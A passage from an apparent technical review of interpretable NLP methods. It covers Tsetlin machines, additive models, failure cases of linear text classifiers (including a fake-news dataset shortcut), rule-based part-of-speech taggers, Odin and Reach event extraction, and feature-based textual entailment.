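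The first kind follows a text that belongs to the category. If the clause already matches the text, the counters for conditions that are true of the text move up with probability (s − 1)/s, and those for false conditions move down with probability 1/s. (The developer chooses s, which is unrelated to the linear classifier's score.) If the clause doesn't match, each of its counters moves down with probability 1/s, so the clause gradually loses conditions and matches more texts. With s at 3, the value used for the hospital records, the two probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. A larger s produces longer, more specific clauses.

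The second kind follows a false alarm, when the machine assigns the category to a text that doesn't belong to it. For each clause that wrongly matched, every missing condition that would have prevented the match moves up by one.

Berge and colleagues follow one clause through three steps:

1. The clause starts with a single condition, that "reacts" is present. The counter for "Voltaren", the name of a painkiller, stands at 100.
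2. A record of a patient with an allergy contains "reacts to Voltaren". The counter moves to 101, and the clause now requires both words.
3. A record of a patient without an allergy contains both words and also "not", which causes a false alarm. The counter for the absence of "not" crosses 100, and the clause becomes: "reacts" and "Voltaren" present, "not" absent.

The machine gives feedback less often as the votes favour the right answer more strongly, and gives none once the margin reaches a set target. This leaves other clauses free to learn different patterns.

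On the hospital records, the Tsetlin machine had an F1 score of 69.3%, compared with 69.9% for naive Bayes, 69.6% for logistic regression and 67.2% for a small neural network. The margins of error are 7 to 11 points, so the test can't show which of the four is best. On medical text, the results show only that the Tsetlin machine's rules did about as well as the weights in the other models, though Berge and colleagues call their results across three data sets "quite conclusive".

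The result for film reviews was clearer, with an accuracy of 89.2%, slightly better than that of the ordinary neural networks in the same test. *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (2025) later reported only 84.6% for a standard Tsetlin machine on IMDB reviews, so the method seems sensitive to its settings and choice of features. A version that also uses word positions reached 88.2%.

The machine needed 10,000 clauses to reach 89.2%. A person can read the clauses that matched one review, but not all 10,000. A machine of this size, like a linear classifier with millions of n-grams, is therefore a glass box only for single decisions.

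Plain Tsetlin machines also have no information about words missing from their training data, and researchers have recently tried to supply it from language models. In *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to break each label into reasons, such as "positive due to plot", and to write example texts for each reason. A simplified Tsetlin machine, whose clauses can only require words to be present, learned groups of typical words from these texts. For one topic in cancer research, the group included "receptor", "proliferation", "growth" and "tumor". The researchers then added these groups to the features of an ordinary Tsetlin machine.

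Gao and colleagues report accuracy comparable to BERT's on several tasks. The LLM is used only during training, so decisions still come from clauses that a person can read. *Clusters are All You Need* (2026) reaches a similar result by having a language model group unlabelled texts by meaning. *torchtsetlin* (2026), a software library for the method, appeared in November.

### From weights to curves

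Additive models also extend the linear sum. They replace each weight with a curve and can add terms for pairs of features. In a linear classifier, the fourth "great" in a review adds as much as the first, but a curve can level off so that the first adds 1.06 and the fourth almost nothing. The pair terms are more important for language. With one, an additive model can exactly reproduce the small black box that outputs 1 only for texts with "good" and without "not", which LIME's linear surrogates couldn't do. The model gives "good" a value of +1 and the pair "good" and "not" a value of −1.

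The Explainable Boosting Machine, developed at Microsoft, is the best-known modern additive model. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) describe its training in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*. The algorithm cycles through the features many times, fitting a small decision tree on one feature at a time to whatever error remains. The repeated cycles prevent a pattern shared by several features from being attributed to only one of them. The algorithm then automatically selects useful pairs of features. On census data about income, the model scored 0.928 on a measure of how well it ranks people, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. XGBoost, a black-box model, scored 0.927, and logistic regression scored 0.907.

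All of Liyanage and Thayasivam's results come from tabular data, and there are reasons to expect less from additive models on text. Most words occur in a given review once or not at all. A curve with only two points holds no more information than a single weight, so for these words the model is no better than a linear classifier. Any gain would have to come from pairs of words, and a vocabulary of 5,000 words has about 12.5 million pairs. A developer could limit the search to pairs containing one of a few words that change the meaning of others, such as "not", "never" and "hardly", and the result would still be short enough to inspect.

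### What goes wrong, and whether the weights show it

Negation is the most familiar problem. A linear classifier gives "not" one fixed weight, although its effect depends on the words that follow. If the features are all single words, "not bad" gets the negative weight of "bad" plus the weight of "not". Adding the phrase "not bad" as a feature solves this case, and a reader can see in the list of weights that its positive weight offsets the negative weight of "bad". The new feature doesn't match "not a bad film", because the two words aren't adjacent.

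Tsetlin clauses and pair terms have the opposite weakness. They can detect "not" anywhere in a text, so they would handle "not a bad film". But the clause from the hospital example would also fail to match "reacts to Voltaren but not to penicillin", missing a real allergy. Suvanto suggests treating negations as features that reverse the weights of nearby words, and words like "very" as features that strengthen them, but hasn't yet tested this.

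Context that spans several sentences is even harder to handle. In one positive review in Suvanto's test set, the reviewer writes "Camera work stinks" and then advises readers to look past the visuals and enjoy the story. The sentence about the camera work alone contributed −9.46, enough to make the classifier label the review negative. After the extension it contributed −6.92, and the classifier labeled the review correctly, but it still did not account for the reviewer's dismissal of the complaint. The weights show which sentence caused the error, but nobody could fix it by editing them, because "stinks" should have a negative weight.

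Words with opposite meanings often have weights of different sizes. Before the extension, "great" had a weight of 1.49 and "terrible" −2.24. Suvanto attributes such differences to how often people use each word. Negative reviews may well mention a great cast or a great idea, which would make "great" the weaker signal. After the extension, the weights were 1.06 and −1.56. Suvanto describes these as slightly more balanced, but both shrank by nearly the same proportion. "Terrible" was 1.50 times as strong as "great" before the extension and 1.47 times afterwards. The imbalance matters mostly to people who read the weights, because they may take it for a mistake when it accurately reflects how reviewers write.

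Wrong labels do more damage, because the training procedure can't distinguish a wrong label from a wrong prediction. Suppose the review with "great" and "terrible" in the worked example was negative but somebody had labelled it positive. The classifier's first prediction would have been right, and every later pass would have made the weight for "terrible" a little less negative. Dropping rare features and stopping when validation accuracy no longer improves both limit the damage. A developer can also look for common words with surprising weights and read the training texts that contain them.

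A classifier's apparent errors are sometimes due to wrong labels. Wahde and colleagues found that some Wikipedia sentences their classifier had called spoken, contrary to their labels, were quotations or pieces of dialogue, so the classifier was arguably right.

### A fake-news detector that recognised Reuters

The most serious failure is when a classifier learns the wrong thing even though every label is correct and its accuracy is nearly perfect. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) used linear classifiers to investigate a popular collection of fake and real news on which researchers routinely report scores above 0.98. All 21,417 real articles came from one news agency, Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones came from websites that fact-checkers had flagged.

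Verma first trained a classifier using only the subject category attached to each article. It scored a perfect 1.000 because real and fake articles had no categories in common. The text also made the two classes easy to separate, since the name "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In an ordinary split, 19.4% of the test articles were exact copies of training articles.

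Removing the categories, the agency's name and the duplicates lowered the F1 score of logistic regression only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The score stayed high because the classifier had learned to recognise a house style from terms that have nothing to do with whether a story is true. The terms weighted most strongly towards "real" included "said", the names of weekdays and "factbox", all typical of agency reports. Those weighted most strongly towards "fake" included "video", "featured image" and "getty images", which are typical of web publishing.

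When Verma removed the 100 words with the strongest weights, the score fell to 0.960. Removing the 1,000 strongest still left it at 0.926. House style affected the whole vocabulary, so the problem was easy to diagnose but couldn't be fixed by deleting words. The remedy would be to train the model on true and false stories from the same publishers.

A more powerful model made the problem worse. Verma trained the classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others, adjusting the results for the smaller share of fake articles in the new test set. The best linear model's score fell from 0.991 to 0.943, while DistilBERT's fell from 0.999 to 0.689. DistilBERT had scored 0.9995 on validation articles from the familiar subjects, so the drop wasn't predictable from its validation score. Verma used only one neural network and didn't tune it, but it did worse than the linear model with all five random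 starting points.

Finally, Verma tested the classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of 1,267 short political statements checked by the website PolitiFact. None of the classifiers matched the 56% accuracy of always answering "real". The test is harsh because the statements average 18 words, while the news articles average about 400. Still, a classifier that had learned anything general about truthfulness should have beaten a constant answer.

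The spoken/written classifier may have a milder form of the same fault. Its spoken sentences came from a few radio programmes and its written ones only from Wikipedia, and Wahde and colleagues warn that this may have inflated all the scores. In their word counts, "yeah" is about 190 times as frequent in the radio transcripts as in Wikipedia, as one would expect of speech. But "footballer" is about 870 times as frequent in Wikipedia, and "relegation" more than 1,200 times. The last two words reflect what Wikipedia covers rather than how people write, so the classifier would probably rate a transcript of two fans discussing relegation as more "written" than it should. Testing it on sports broadcasts and printed interviews would show how much of the 0.953 depends on subject matter.

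## Tagging parts of speech with readable rules

A part-of-speech tagger labels every word with its grammatical class, such as noun, verb or adjective. In "The brown fox jumps over the chicken coop", it should label "brown" an adjective and "jumps" a verb. Programs for translation and keyword extraction often use these tags as an intermediate step, so a wrong tag can cause later errors. Readable taggers have existed for decades, and on the standard tests they score little more than a percentage point below neural ones.

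### Why guessing works so well

Many words can be more than one part of speech. "Brown" is a verb in "Can you brown the butter?" and a noun in "a warm brown". In the textbook chapter *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count the tags in two standard collections of English. About 85% of the distinct words have only one tag, but the others are so common that they make up 55 to 67% of running text. The word "back" can have six different tags.

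A program can tag most words correctly without using context. A unigram tagger gives each word the tag it had most often in the training text. In the Brown corpus, a collection of about a million words that is more than 50 years old, "brown" is an adjective 61 times out of 65, so "adjective" is nearly always the right guess. Suvanto puts the accuracy of this method at about 0.85 to 0.93, depending on the texts and the set of tags, which leaves the remaining errors for more sophisticated taggers to reduce.

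### Hand-written constraints

ENGCG, a tagger from the University of Helsinki, works by elimination, as Voutilainen (1995) describes in *A syntax-based part-of-speech analyser*. A lexicon called ENGTWOL, with more than 80,000 entries, lists every possible reading of each word; "that" has five. Hand-written constraints then delete the readings that are impossible in context. For example, a rule against verbs directly after determiners leaves only the noun reading of "table" in "the table". The 1995 version had 1,185 constraints, most of which could use context beyond the neighbouring word. According to *Tagging accurately*, ENGCG's developers used over 100 million words of text to build and test the system.

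If no constraint excludes a reading, the tagger keeps it. Voutilainen also added some rougher constraints and a syntactic parser, which analyses whole sentences, to settle the remaining cases. In a test on 38,202 words, each stage resolved more words but also deleted more correct readings:

| After this stage | Words still ambiguous | Words without their correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | 39.0% | 0.08% |
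| Main constraints | 6.2% | 0.32% |
| Rougher constraints | 3.2% | 0.59% |
| Syntactic parser | 0.6% | 0.74% |

Samuelsson and Voutilainen (1997), in *Comparing a Linguistic and a Stochastic Tagger*, tested a later version of the constraint tagger, with 3,600 constraints, against a statistical tagger on 55,000 words of new text. They let both taggers leave more than one tag on some words. At an average of 1.026 tags per word, the statistical tagger lost the correct tag for 3.72% of words and the constraint tagger for 0.43%. At 1.07 tags per word, the figures were 2.80% and 0.10%.

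Voutilainen was the main author of the winning tagger, but two linguists had prepared the correct answers independently, without seeing either tagger's output. The lexicon is a more serious complication. When the statistical tagger had to choose one tag per word, it got about 4.7% wrong, and words missing from its training text accounted for 2 of those percentage points. The hand-written constraints therefore probably explain only part of the winning tagger's advantage. They also took considerable effort to write, which the comparison didn't measure.

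### Rules learned from mistakes

Brill (1995), in *Transformation-Based Error-Driven Learning and Natural Language Processing*, found a way to get readable rules without writing them by hand. The algorithm needs a text that people have already tagged:

1. Give every word its commonest tag. Label unknown words proper nouns if they have a capital letter and common nouns otherwise. (A separate list of learned rules then improves these guesses, mostly from word endings.)
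2. Try out rules that fit a set of templates, such as "change tag A to tag B if the previous word has tag C".
3. For each rule, subtract the number of errors it would introduce from the number it would correct.
4. Apply the rule with the best result to the whole text and add it to the end of the list.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no rule improves the text by more than a set amount.

To tag a new text, the program starts with the same simple guesses and applies the rules in order. The first rule it learned from *Wall Street Journal* articles changes a noun to a verb after "to", which corrects the tag for "conflict" in "to conflict with". A reader can see from the rule alone that it will also tag "work" as a verb in "I walked to work", unless a later rule changes it back. For example, one of the rules for unknown words tags any word ending in "-s" as a plural noun, including "actress", and a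 later rule changes words ending in "-ss" back to singular.

The finished tagger had 447 rules for context and 243 for unknown words. It raised accuracy on 150,000 test words from 92.4% to 96.6%. In a separate comparison, in which the taggers had a list of every word's possible tags, it reached 97.2%. A statistical tagger with 10,000 probabilities had scored 96.7%, which Brill's tagger matched with its first 82 rules.

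The rules are harder to edit because they run in order. A later rule may check a tag that an earlier one changed, so someone who edits the earlier rule can't be sure of the result without running the rest. *A Robust Transformation-Based Learning Approach Using Ripple Down Rules for Part-of-Speech Tagging* (2014) instead arranges the rules in a tree and learns each new rule from only a subset of the errors. The stated aim is speed, but the tree should also make it easier to find the rule responsible for a particular tag.

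### Statistical and neural taggers

Most other taggers learn numbers instead of rules. Hunpos, for example, uses a hidden Markov model, which combines the probability of each word given its tag with the probability of each tag given the tags before it, and picks the most likely sequence. A person could repeat the arithmetic, but the numbers are easy to misread. In Brill's example of the entries for "half" in a tagger of this kind, the predeterminer tag (as in "half the money") has the highest probability, 0.04, while the noun tag has only 0.0007. Yet "half" is most often a noun in the same text. Each probability measures what fraction of the words with that tag are "half", not how often "half" has that tag.

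The Stanford and Perceptron taggers add up weighted features, much like the linear text classifiers. *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (Manning, 2011) describes a version of the Stanford tagger with 737,955 features, so a person could at best follow individual decisions. Neural taggers are black boxes. ACL's table of published results, *POS Tagging (State of the art)*, includes neural taggers with accuracies of 97.55% to 97.85% on the *Wall Street Journal* text. Jurafsky and Martin report an accuracy of about 97% for English regardless of the algorithm.

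Human performance has been put at about 97%, which is why many researchers regard the task as solved. Manning disagrees, because a tagger that gets 97.3% of words right gets only about 56% of sentences completely right, and one bad tag can spoil the analysis of a sentence. He traces the human figure to an estimate in a file that came with the *Wall Street Journal* data, and thinks many of the human errors were due to carelessness. The two linguists in the Helsinki test agreed on 99.3% of words before any discussion, though they had a detailed manual and a set of tags designed to avoid vague distinctions.

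### Two collections of difficult sentences

The Chalmers group tested whether 97% holds up on new text. In *A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers*, Wahde, Suvanto and Della Vedova (2024) took about 67,000 example sentences from Wiktionary, an online dictionary that separates each word's uses as a noun, verb and so on, so each sentence came with the correct tag for one word. They removed wrong and ambiguous cases by hand, then kept only the 2,227 sentences in which at least one of four standard taggers had made a mistake.

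A second collection, which Suvanto calls the data set in Paper B, contains 1,123 short sentences, averaging about five tokens, on which taggers disagreed about one word. People checked the tags for all the words, so it can also serve as training data. Suvanto, in *Part-of-speech taggers’ performance reduces on novel data sets*, compares the results:

| Tagger | Brown corpus | *Wall Street Journal* | Dictionary sentences | Short sentences |
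|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brill | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.473 | 0.516 |
| Hunpos | 0.919 | 0.987 | 0.482 | 0.521 |
| Stanford | 0.940 | 0.967 | 0.673 | 0.836 |
| Perceptron | 0.917 | 0.974 | 0.561 | 0.481 |
| Neural | 0.949 | 0.972 | 0.868 | 0.946 |

The first four taggers scored low on the dictionary sentences mostly because of how the sentences were selected. The Stanford tagger got about 728 of them wrong, and the set was designed to include every mistake it made in the larger collection. Its error rate on that collection was about 1% if nearly all of the 67,000 sentences passed the manual check, and about 2% if only half did.

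The neural tagger was not used in the selection, so its score of 0.868 is much more informative. The sentences are still difficult for it, since Wahde and colleagues found that it often fails in similar circumstances to the other taggers. The test also leaves out the easy words that raise ordinary scores. About 93% of the words it checks are verbs, nouns or adjectives, and a unigram tagger scores only 0.31.

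The two older collections provide better evidence about ordinary text because nobody chose their sentences for difficulty. Brill's tagger, which the group trained on half of the Brown corpus, scores 6 points lower on the *Wall Street Journal*. The other four taggers were trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and lose between 2 and 7 points on the Brown corpus. Some of the loss may come from different tagging conventions, and the scores on familiar text may be too high because the random samples could include training sentences. Even so, 97% looks optimistic for text from a new source.

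Many of the mistakes are elementary. In about a third of the sentences where a tagger mistook a verb for a noun, it tagged no word as a verb, as in "The glue sets in five minutes". The neural tagger labels "lit" a noun in "He walked down the lit corridor", but tags the sentence correctly if "dark" replaces "lit". Some errors reflect the age of the training texts, such as tagging "text" as a noun in "Just text me when you get here".

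Newer models do better than older taggers on ambiguous words and non-standard text. In *A Test Collection for Part-of-Speech Tagging and Word Sense Disambiguation*, Krovetz (2026) tested taggers on words such as "train" and "novel", whose meaning changes with their part of speech. The Stanford tagger and an older statistical one scored 68%, and a recent neural model scored 92%. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports that the best LLM result on Late Modern English letters was about 97%, against about 94% for CLAWS, an older tagger. On a letter written by a lower-class woman in highly non-standard English, the figures were 96.3% and 77.4%. Readable taggers may therefore be much further behind on unusual text than on standard tests.

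### Correcting a tagger with rules

Brill pointed out in 1995 that learned rules can also correct another tagger's output, and that the resulting list of rules describes that tagger's mistakes in readable form. *Part-of-Speech Taggers Make Errors on Unambiguous Sentences* (Suvanto, Wahde and Della Vedova, 2025) tries a related method, using the short sentences as training data.

One of these sentences is "she started to laugh", in which a tagger labelled "laugh" a noun. The program generates every rule it can from the surrounding words, their endings and their tags. If a rule could check one of these properties, or nothing, at each of the three preceding positions, this sentence alone would produce 63 candidates. Suvanto gives one example:

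- the previous word is "to"
- the word before that ends in "-ed"
- the word before that is a pronoun
- therefore, label the current word a verb

This rule corrects "laugh", but it would also make "work" a verb in "she walked to work". The program therefore tests all the candidate rules on a separate data set. It discards any rule that applies fewer than *m* times or causes at least *k* errors, where the developer chooses *m* and *k*. For each word, the program tries the remaining rules in a fixed order and stops at the first one that applies.

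| Tagger | Training sentences, before | After | Test sentences, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brill | 0.516 | 0.827 | 0.465 | 0.504 |
| Hunpos | 0.521 | 0.854 | 0.496 | 0.529 |
| Stanford | 0.836 | 0.934 | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| Perceptron | 0.481 | 0.785 | 0.574 | 0.589 |
| Neural | 0.9457 | 0.9697 | 0.8845 | 0.8878 |

The test sentences are the dictionary sentences left after removing some further ambiguous cases. The rules removed between 44% and 70% of each tagger's errors on the training sentences, but only 3% to 7% on the test sentences. The scores cover just one word per sentence, so they don't include any new mistakes the rules made on the other words.

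Most of the rules evidently fit the particular sentences they came from. For example, the neural tagger labels "bus" a noun in "He was hired to bus tables". The "laugh" rule would correct this if it didn't require a pronoun three places back, where this sentence has "was". Removing that condition would fix "bus" but also allow more mistakes like the one with "walked to work". Filtering on separate data removes harmful rules but can't supply rules for patterns that never occurred in training.

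Suvanto and colleagues call the improvement "rather small" and suspect that they had too little training data. That is plausible, since Brill's algorithm learned its context rules from 600,000 words, compared with their 5,850 tokens, and its rules removed about 55% of the errors on new text. But Brill's rules corrected a much weaker tagger on ordinary sentences, so more data might not help the neural tagger nearly as much. Even with better rules, the neural tagger would remain a black box wherever no rule applied.

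### When more than one tag is right

Some disagreements have no single correct answer. In "brown fox", "brown" is clearly an adjective. But "red fox" is also the name of a species, and taggers conventionally label both parts of a compound noun as nouns. Suvanto considers adjective–noun and noun–noun equally correct for "red fox". In "she was surprised when she came home", "surprised" could be a verb for something that happened to her or an adjective for the state she was in.

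The Chalmers group removed cases like these, so such cases don't explain the mistakes on its sentences, but they do affect ordinary scores. Manning examined 100 errors by the Stanford tagger and judged that 12% involved unclear cases. Another 28% came from inconsistent or missing guidelines, and in 15.5% the supposedly correct tag was wrong. For example, the people who tagged the *Wall Street Journal* text labelled expressions such as "the '30s" as numbers about as often as plural nouns. Better guidelines would settle that case, but Manning doubts that a small set of categories can adequately describe every word.

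A tagger can also give a word more than one tag. ENGCG keeps any reading that its constraints don't exclude. Brill trained additional rules that add a tag to a word instead of replacing one. With 250 of these rules, the tagger included the correct tag for 99.1% of words, up from 96.5%, and gave an average of 1.5 tags per word. For "red", such a tagger could offer both adjective and noun, and leave the choice to a program or a person with more context.

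## Extracting facts and judging entailment

Information extraction turns sentences into structured facts that a program can store, count and search. An extractor would convert "RAS phosphorylates MEK" into a record with an event (phosphorylation), a cause (RAS) and a target (MEK). Readable extractors use rules much like those of the taggers, and many of the rules check parts of speech.

### A rule at work

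Mihai Surdeanu's group at the University of Arizona developed Odin, a language for writing extraction rules. *Description of the Odin Event Extraction Framework and Rule Language* (Valenzuela-Escárcega, Hahn-Powell and Surdeanu, 2015) explains it with the sentence "The phosphorylation of MEK by RAS inhibits the ubiquitination of TGF." MEK, RAS and TGF are proteins. Phosphorylation attaches a phosphate group to a protein, and ubiquitination attaches another protein, ubiquitin.

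Before any event rule runs, other software marks the protein names and parses the sentence, linking each word to the word it depends on. In this sentence, the parser links "MEK" to "phosphorylation" through "of", and "RAS" to "phosphorylation" through "by". The rule for phosphorylation has three parts:

- the trigger is the word "phosphorylation"
- the target is a protein linked to the trigger through "of"
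- the cause, which is optional, is a protein linked to the trigger through "by"

The rule matches and produces the fact that RAS phosphorylates MEK. A nearly identical rule finds the ubiquitination of TGF, with no cause. Another rule matches the verb "inhibit" when its subject and object are both events. It can't match at first, because no events have been extracted yet, but Odin keeps applying the rules until none finds anything new. On a later pass, this rule records that the phosphorylation inhibits the ubiquitination.

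A person can follow each of these steps and see how a gap in one rule causes later rules to fail. If the author had written "the tagging of TGF with ubiquitin", the ubiquitination rule would not have matched, and Odin would have missed the inhibition too.

The parser is less transparent than the rules. It is a model trained on sentences that people have analysed, and its mistakes can cause errors in the rules' output. An Odin program is therefore a glass box only from the parse onwards, and its users have to trust the parse itself. Where the parser is unreliable, a developer can write rules about neighbouring words instead.

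### Reading cancer research

The group's largest test of Odin was Reach, a system that extracts protein interactions from biomedical papers. Valenzuela-Escárcega, Babur and colleagues (2018) kept its rules to 154 templates, as they describe in *Large-scale automated machine reading discovers new cancer-driving mechanisms*. They listed ten common ways of expressing an event in English, such as the passive ("RhoA is ubiquitinated by Smurf1") and the compound noun ("RhoA ubiquitination by Smurf1"). Each template covers one construction and leaves the verb blank, so correcting a template corrects it for every kind of event that uses it. Writing the templates took one to two person-months, according to Surdeanu (2020) in *Our Quest for Interpretable Natural Language Processing*.

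Reach uses extra procedures for meanings that a single rule would get wrong. In "decreased PTPN13 expression enhances EphrinB1 phosphorylation", the verb alone suggests that PTPN13 promotes the phosphorylation. Reach follows the links in the parse, finds "decreased" and changes the relation from promotion to inhibition.

Developers measure an extractor by its precision, the share of extracted facts that are right, and its recall, the share of the text's facts that it extracts. On phosphorylation events from a 2013 competition, Reach had a precision of 92.9% and a recall of 56.0%. TEES, a machine-learning system, had a precision of 83.9% and a recall of 83.5%. Reach had not been used on these texts before, whereas the developers of TEES had trained it for the competition and tuned it on this part of the data.

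The Reach team then worked out why their system had missed so much. Of every 100 phosphorylation events, it missed 44, which break down roughly as follows:

| Cause of the miss | Events per 100 |
|---|---|
| Event packed into one word, such as "phospho-p38" | 26 |
| No rule for the wording | 7 |
| Wrong parse | 4 |
| Wrong cause identified | 3 |
| Misspelling in the paper, such as "phosphorlyation" | 3 |
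| Participant that only an expert could supply | 1 |

Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues attribute the single-word events to a difference in task definition, since they hadn't built Reach to look inside words. In the best case, where Reach handled all of these events correctly, its recall would be 81.9%, close to that of TEES. With a breakdown like this, a developer can see why a rule system missed a sentence and estimate how much each repair would improve it.

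Hand-written rules typically have high precision and low recall. Unforeseen wording usually matches no rule, so the system misses the fact instead of extracting a wrong one. These omissions are easy to overlook because someone who checks only the extracted facts will find them mostly correct.

Precision also falls on harder material. In an evaluation that the research organisation MITRE ran for the US military's research agency, several teams had a week to extract many kinds of interaction from 1,000 papers about the protein Ras. About 62% of Reach's extractions were largely correct, according to its developers' analysis of a joint submission. Reach produced an estimated 486 correct interactions a day. A pipeline of machine-learning components had a similar precision, 59%, but produced only 62 a day. Its developers had trained it on the competition data, which used different definitions of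 events. Both kinds of system evidently lose recall when the task differs from the one they were built for.

Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues then ran Reach on more than a million open-access papers and gave the results to an algorithm that looks for genes driving cancer. For breast cancer, the algorithm found seven candidate genes that it had missed both with only a hand-curated database and with no prior knowledge. An outside cancer researcher checked 51 of the interactions behind such findings, across several cancers, and judged 65% of them correct.

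Keeping only interactions that Reach had found at least twice raised this to 80% but left 21 interactions. The filter therefore removed about 14 wrong interactions and about 16 correct ones. Of the 18 errors in the full set, seven came from complicated syntax and four from misidentified names, such as mistaking the chemical BPA for a protein. Another four came from hedged statements, where researchers had only "investigated whether" one protein promotes another. A rule for hedges might fix these, but the misparsed sentences are harder to fix because their errors arise outside the rules.

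### Why companies kept their rules

By the time Reach appeared, most researchers had stopped working on purely rule-based extraction. In *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013) counted the methods used in 177 papers from three leading conferences and in 41 commercial products. All the papers and products dealt with entity extraction, which means finding names of people, companies and the like.

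| | Rules only | Mixture | Machine learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers, 2003–2012 | 3.5% | 21% | 75% |
| All vendors, 2013 | 45% | 22% | 33% |
| Large vendors, 2013 | 67% | 17% | 17% |

The three worked at IBM, one of the large vendors that used only rules, and had helped develop its rule system, SystemT. They classified the products from analysts' reports and marketing literature, which is weaker evidence than looking at the software, but the gap is too wide for a few misclassified products to explain. They also complained that researchers who used rules tended to hide them behind phrases such as "dependency restrictions" and "seed dictionaries".

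They explain this by saying that companies and researchers judge systems by different standards. A researcher scores a system against a fixed set of labelled examples, but a company's definition of "product" or "revenue" may be specific to that company and change next month. If a customer decides that personal names should no longer include titles such as "Dr", a developer can delete a few rules, whereas a machine-learning system needs retraining. Lawyers searching a company's emails may care far more about executives' names than about others, a preference that an average score doesn't capture.

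Developers write SystemT's rules in AQL, a language that resembles the database language SQL. They might define a first name as any word in one dictionary, a surname as any word in another, and a person as a first name directly followed by a surname. The developer specifies only what counts as a match, and SystemT chooses an efficient order for the searches. This avoids a difficulty with Brill's tagger, where changing the order of the rules could change the result. Chiticariu and colleagues report that such systems can process megabytes of text per second on one processor core, even for complex tasks like recognising names.

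They list ease of maintenance as an advantage of rules and tedious manual labour as a drawback. Both can be true, since changing one familiar rule is quick but keeping up with new wordings is not. The more rules there are, the more likely a new one is to overlap with an old one. Templates like those in Reach reduce repetition but don't cover vocabulary that their writers didn't anticipate.

The survey is thirteen years old and predates LLMs, so it is a poor guide to what companies use today.

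### Rules that a machine proposes

If writing rules is the main expense, a machine could draft them and leave people to do the editing. Valenzuela-Escárcega, Hahn-Powell and colleagues (2016), in *Snaptogrid*, convert a trained classifier into rules. Surdeanu's lecture gives the procedure:

1. Train logistic regression to find events, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
2. Rewrite each remaining feature as an Odin rule, for example "a protein that is the passive subject of a phosphorylation verb".
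3. Round each rule's weight to a whole number of votes, such as +2 or −1.
4. Give the rules to people to edit.

Rounding is needed because people can hardly make sense of hundreds of unrestricted decimal weights, but it discards information. In one example, the verb "recruit" gets two votes for binding, as in "one protein recruits another", and one vote for localization, as in "the protein is recruited to the cytoplasm". An editor can see the conflict at once and add a condition about what follows the verb.

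Two linguists had about an hour to improve the rules, without access to the training data. They made 22 recommendations, such as accepting "the K-Ras protein" wherever a rule accepted "K-Ras". Surdeanu reports that the edits recovered almost all of the performance lost in the conversion to rules. The result is encouraging because the linguists needed only their knowledge of English to find the faults. The model still had many rules, but Surdeanu expected further techniques to cut the number by more than a factor of ten.

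Because neural networks have no list of readable features to convert, Surdeanu's group trained a network to both classify events and write an Odin rule for each one. It learned to translate sentences into rules from examples that paired sentences with the hand-written rules that matched them, including about 15,000 pairs from extra papers. Learning both tasks together made the classification more accurate. The rules it wrote sometimes left out necessary words or included words that weren't in the sentence.

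How transparent this is depends on how people use the rules. A rule that only accompanies the network's prediction may not reflect how the network made it, just as a chain of thought may not. But if a developer collects the rules, corrects them and runs them without the network, the rules alone determine the prediction.

The group's third method needs hardly any labelled data. A person supplies ten example names for each category, such as "Germany" for places. The program learns embeddings for names and for the phrases around them, so that "city of ___" is close to the names of places. It then exports the phrases closest to each category as rules. Counting alone would be less reliable, because "city of ___" also matches the film *City of God*. Experts can edit the exported rules, which Surdeanu says improves them further.

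An LLM could now draft such rules from a description and a few examples, and the extractor would stay readable because only the rules would run. Linguists would still have to check what each rule matches and what it misses.

### Does one sentence follow from another?

Textual entailment is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. "A blonde woman is walking" entails "A person is walking". The same premise contradicts "Nobody is walking" and is neutral towards "A woman is walking home", which might be true or false. A program that checks claims against a document has to make such judgements.

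The most transparent systems for judging entailment build proofs. MonaLog, for example, follows explicit rules to replace words step by step, such as "woman" with "person". If it finds neither a proof nor a contradiction, it labels the pair "neutral", so a missing rule leads to a missed inference, much as it leads to a missed fact in fact extraction.

Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026), in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, use a classifier instead. Their system, SLITE, computes 17 numbers for each pair of sentences and feeds them to logistic regression. It first looks up the hypothesis's nouns and verbs, with their modifiers, in ConceptNet, a public network of relations between concepts. Each one is either equivalent to or more general than something in the premise, more specific, opposite, or unrelated. One of the features combines these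 groups:

score = (e + 0.1s) / (1 + uH)

Here e is the share of the hypothesis's nouns and verbs that are equivalent or more general, s is the share that are more specific, and u is the share with no relation. H, a measure calculated from word embeddings, matters only if some words are unrelated. The score is 0 if even one of the words is an opposite.

For "A blonde woman is walking" and "A person is walking", "person" is more general than "woman" and "walking" is the same, so e is 1 and the score is 1. If the sentences are swapped, "woman" is more specific than "person", so e and s are both 0.5 and the score is 0.55. The feature captures the direction of entailment, while an ordinary similarity measure gives the same value both ways.

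The main test was SICK, a collection of simple sentence pairs that people have labelled. Its test set has 4,906 pairs, and always answering "neutral" would get 57% of them right. An easier version leaves out the neutral pairs.

| System | Accuracy, three answers | Accuracy, no neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SLITE, all 17 features | 82.8% | 95.8% |
| SLITE without its nine embedding features | 79.6% | 95.5% |
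| SLITE with only the nine embedding features | 78.2% | 92.1% |
| MonaLog | 77.2% | – |
| RoBERTa (neural network) | – | 98% |

Torres-Moreno and colleagues emphasise that SLITE comes within two points of RoBERTa, but it does so only on the easier version of the task. For the full task, a better comparison uses the pairs whose labels stayed the same when other researchers relabelled SICK by strict logic. On those pairs, BERT scored 88.7% and SLITE 85.9%. On the pairs whose labels changed, SLITE was well ahead after training on the new labels (50.8% against 29.4%), but was still wrong about half the time.

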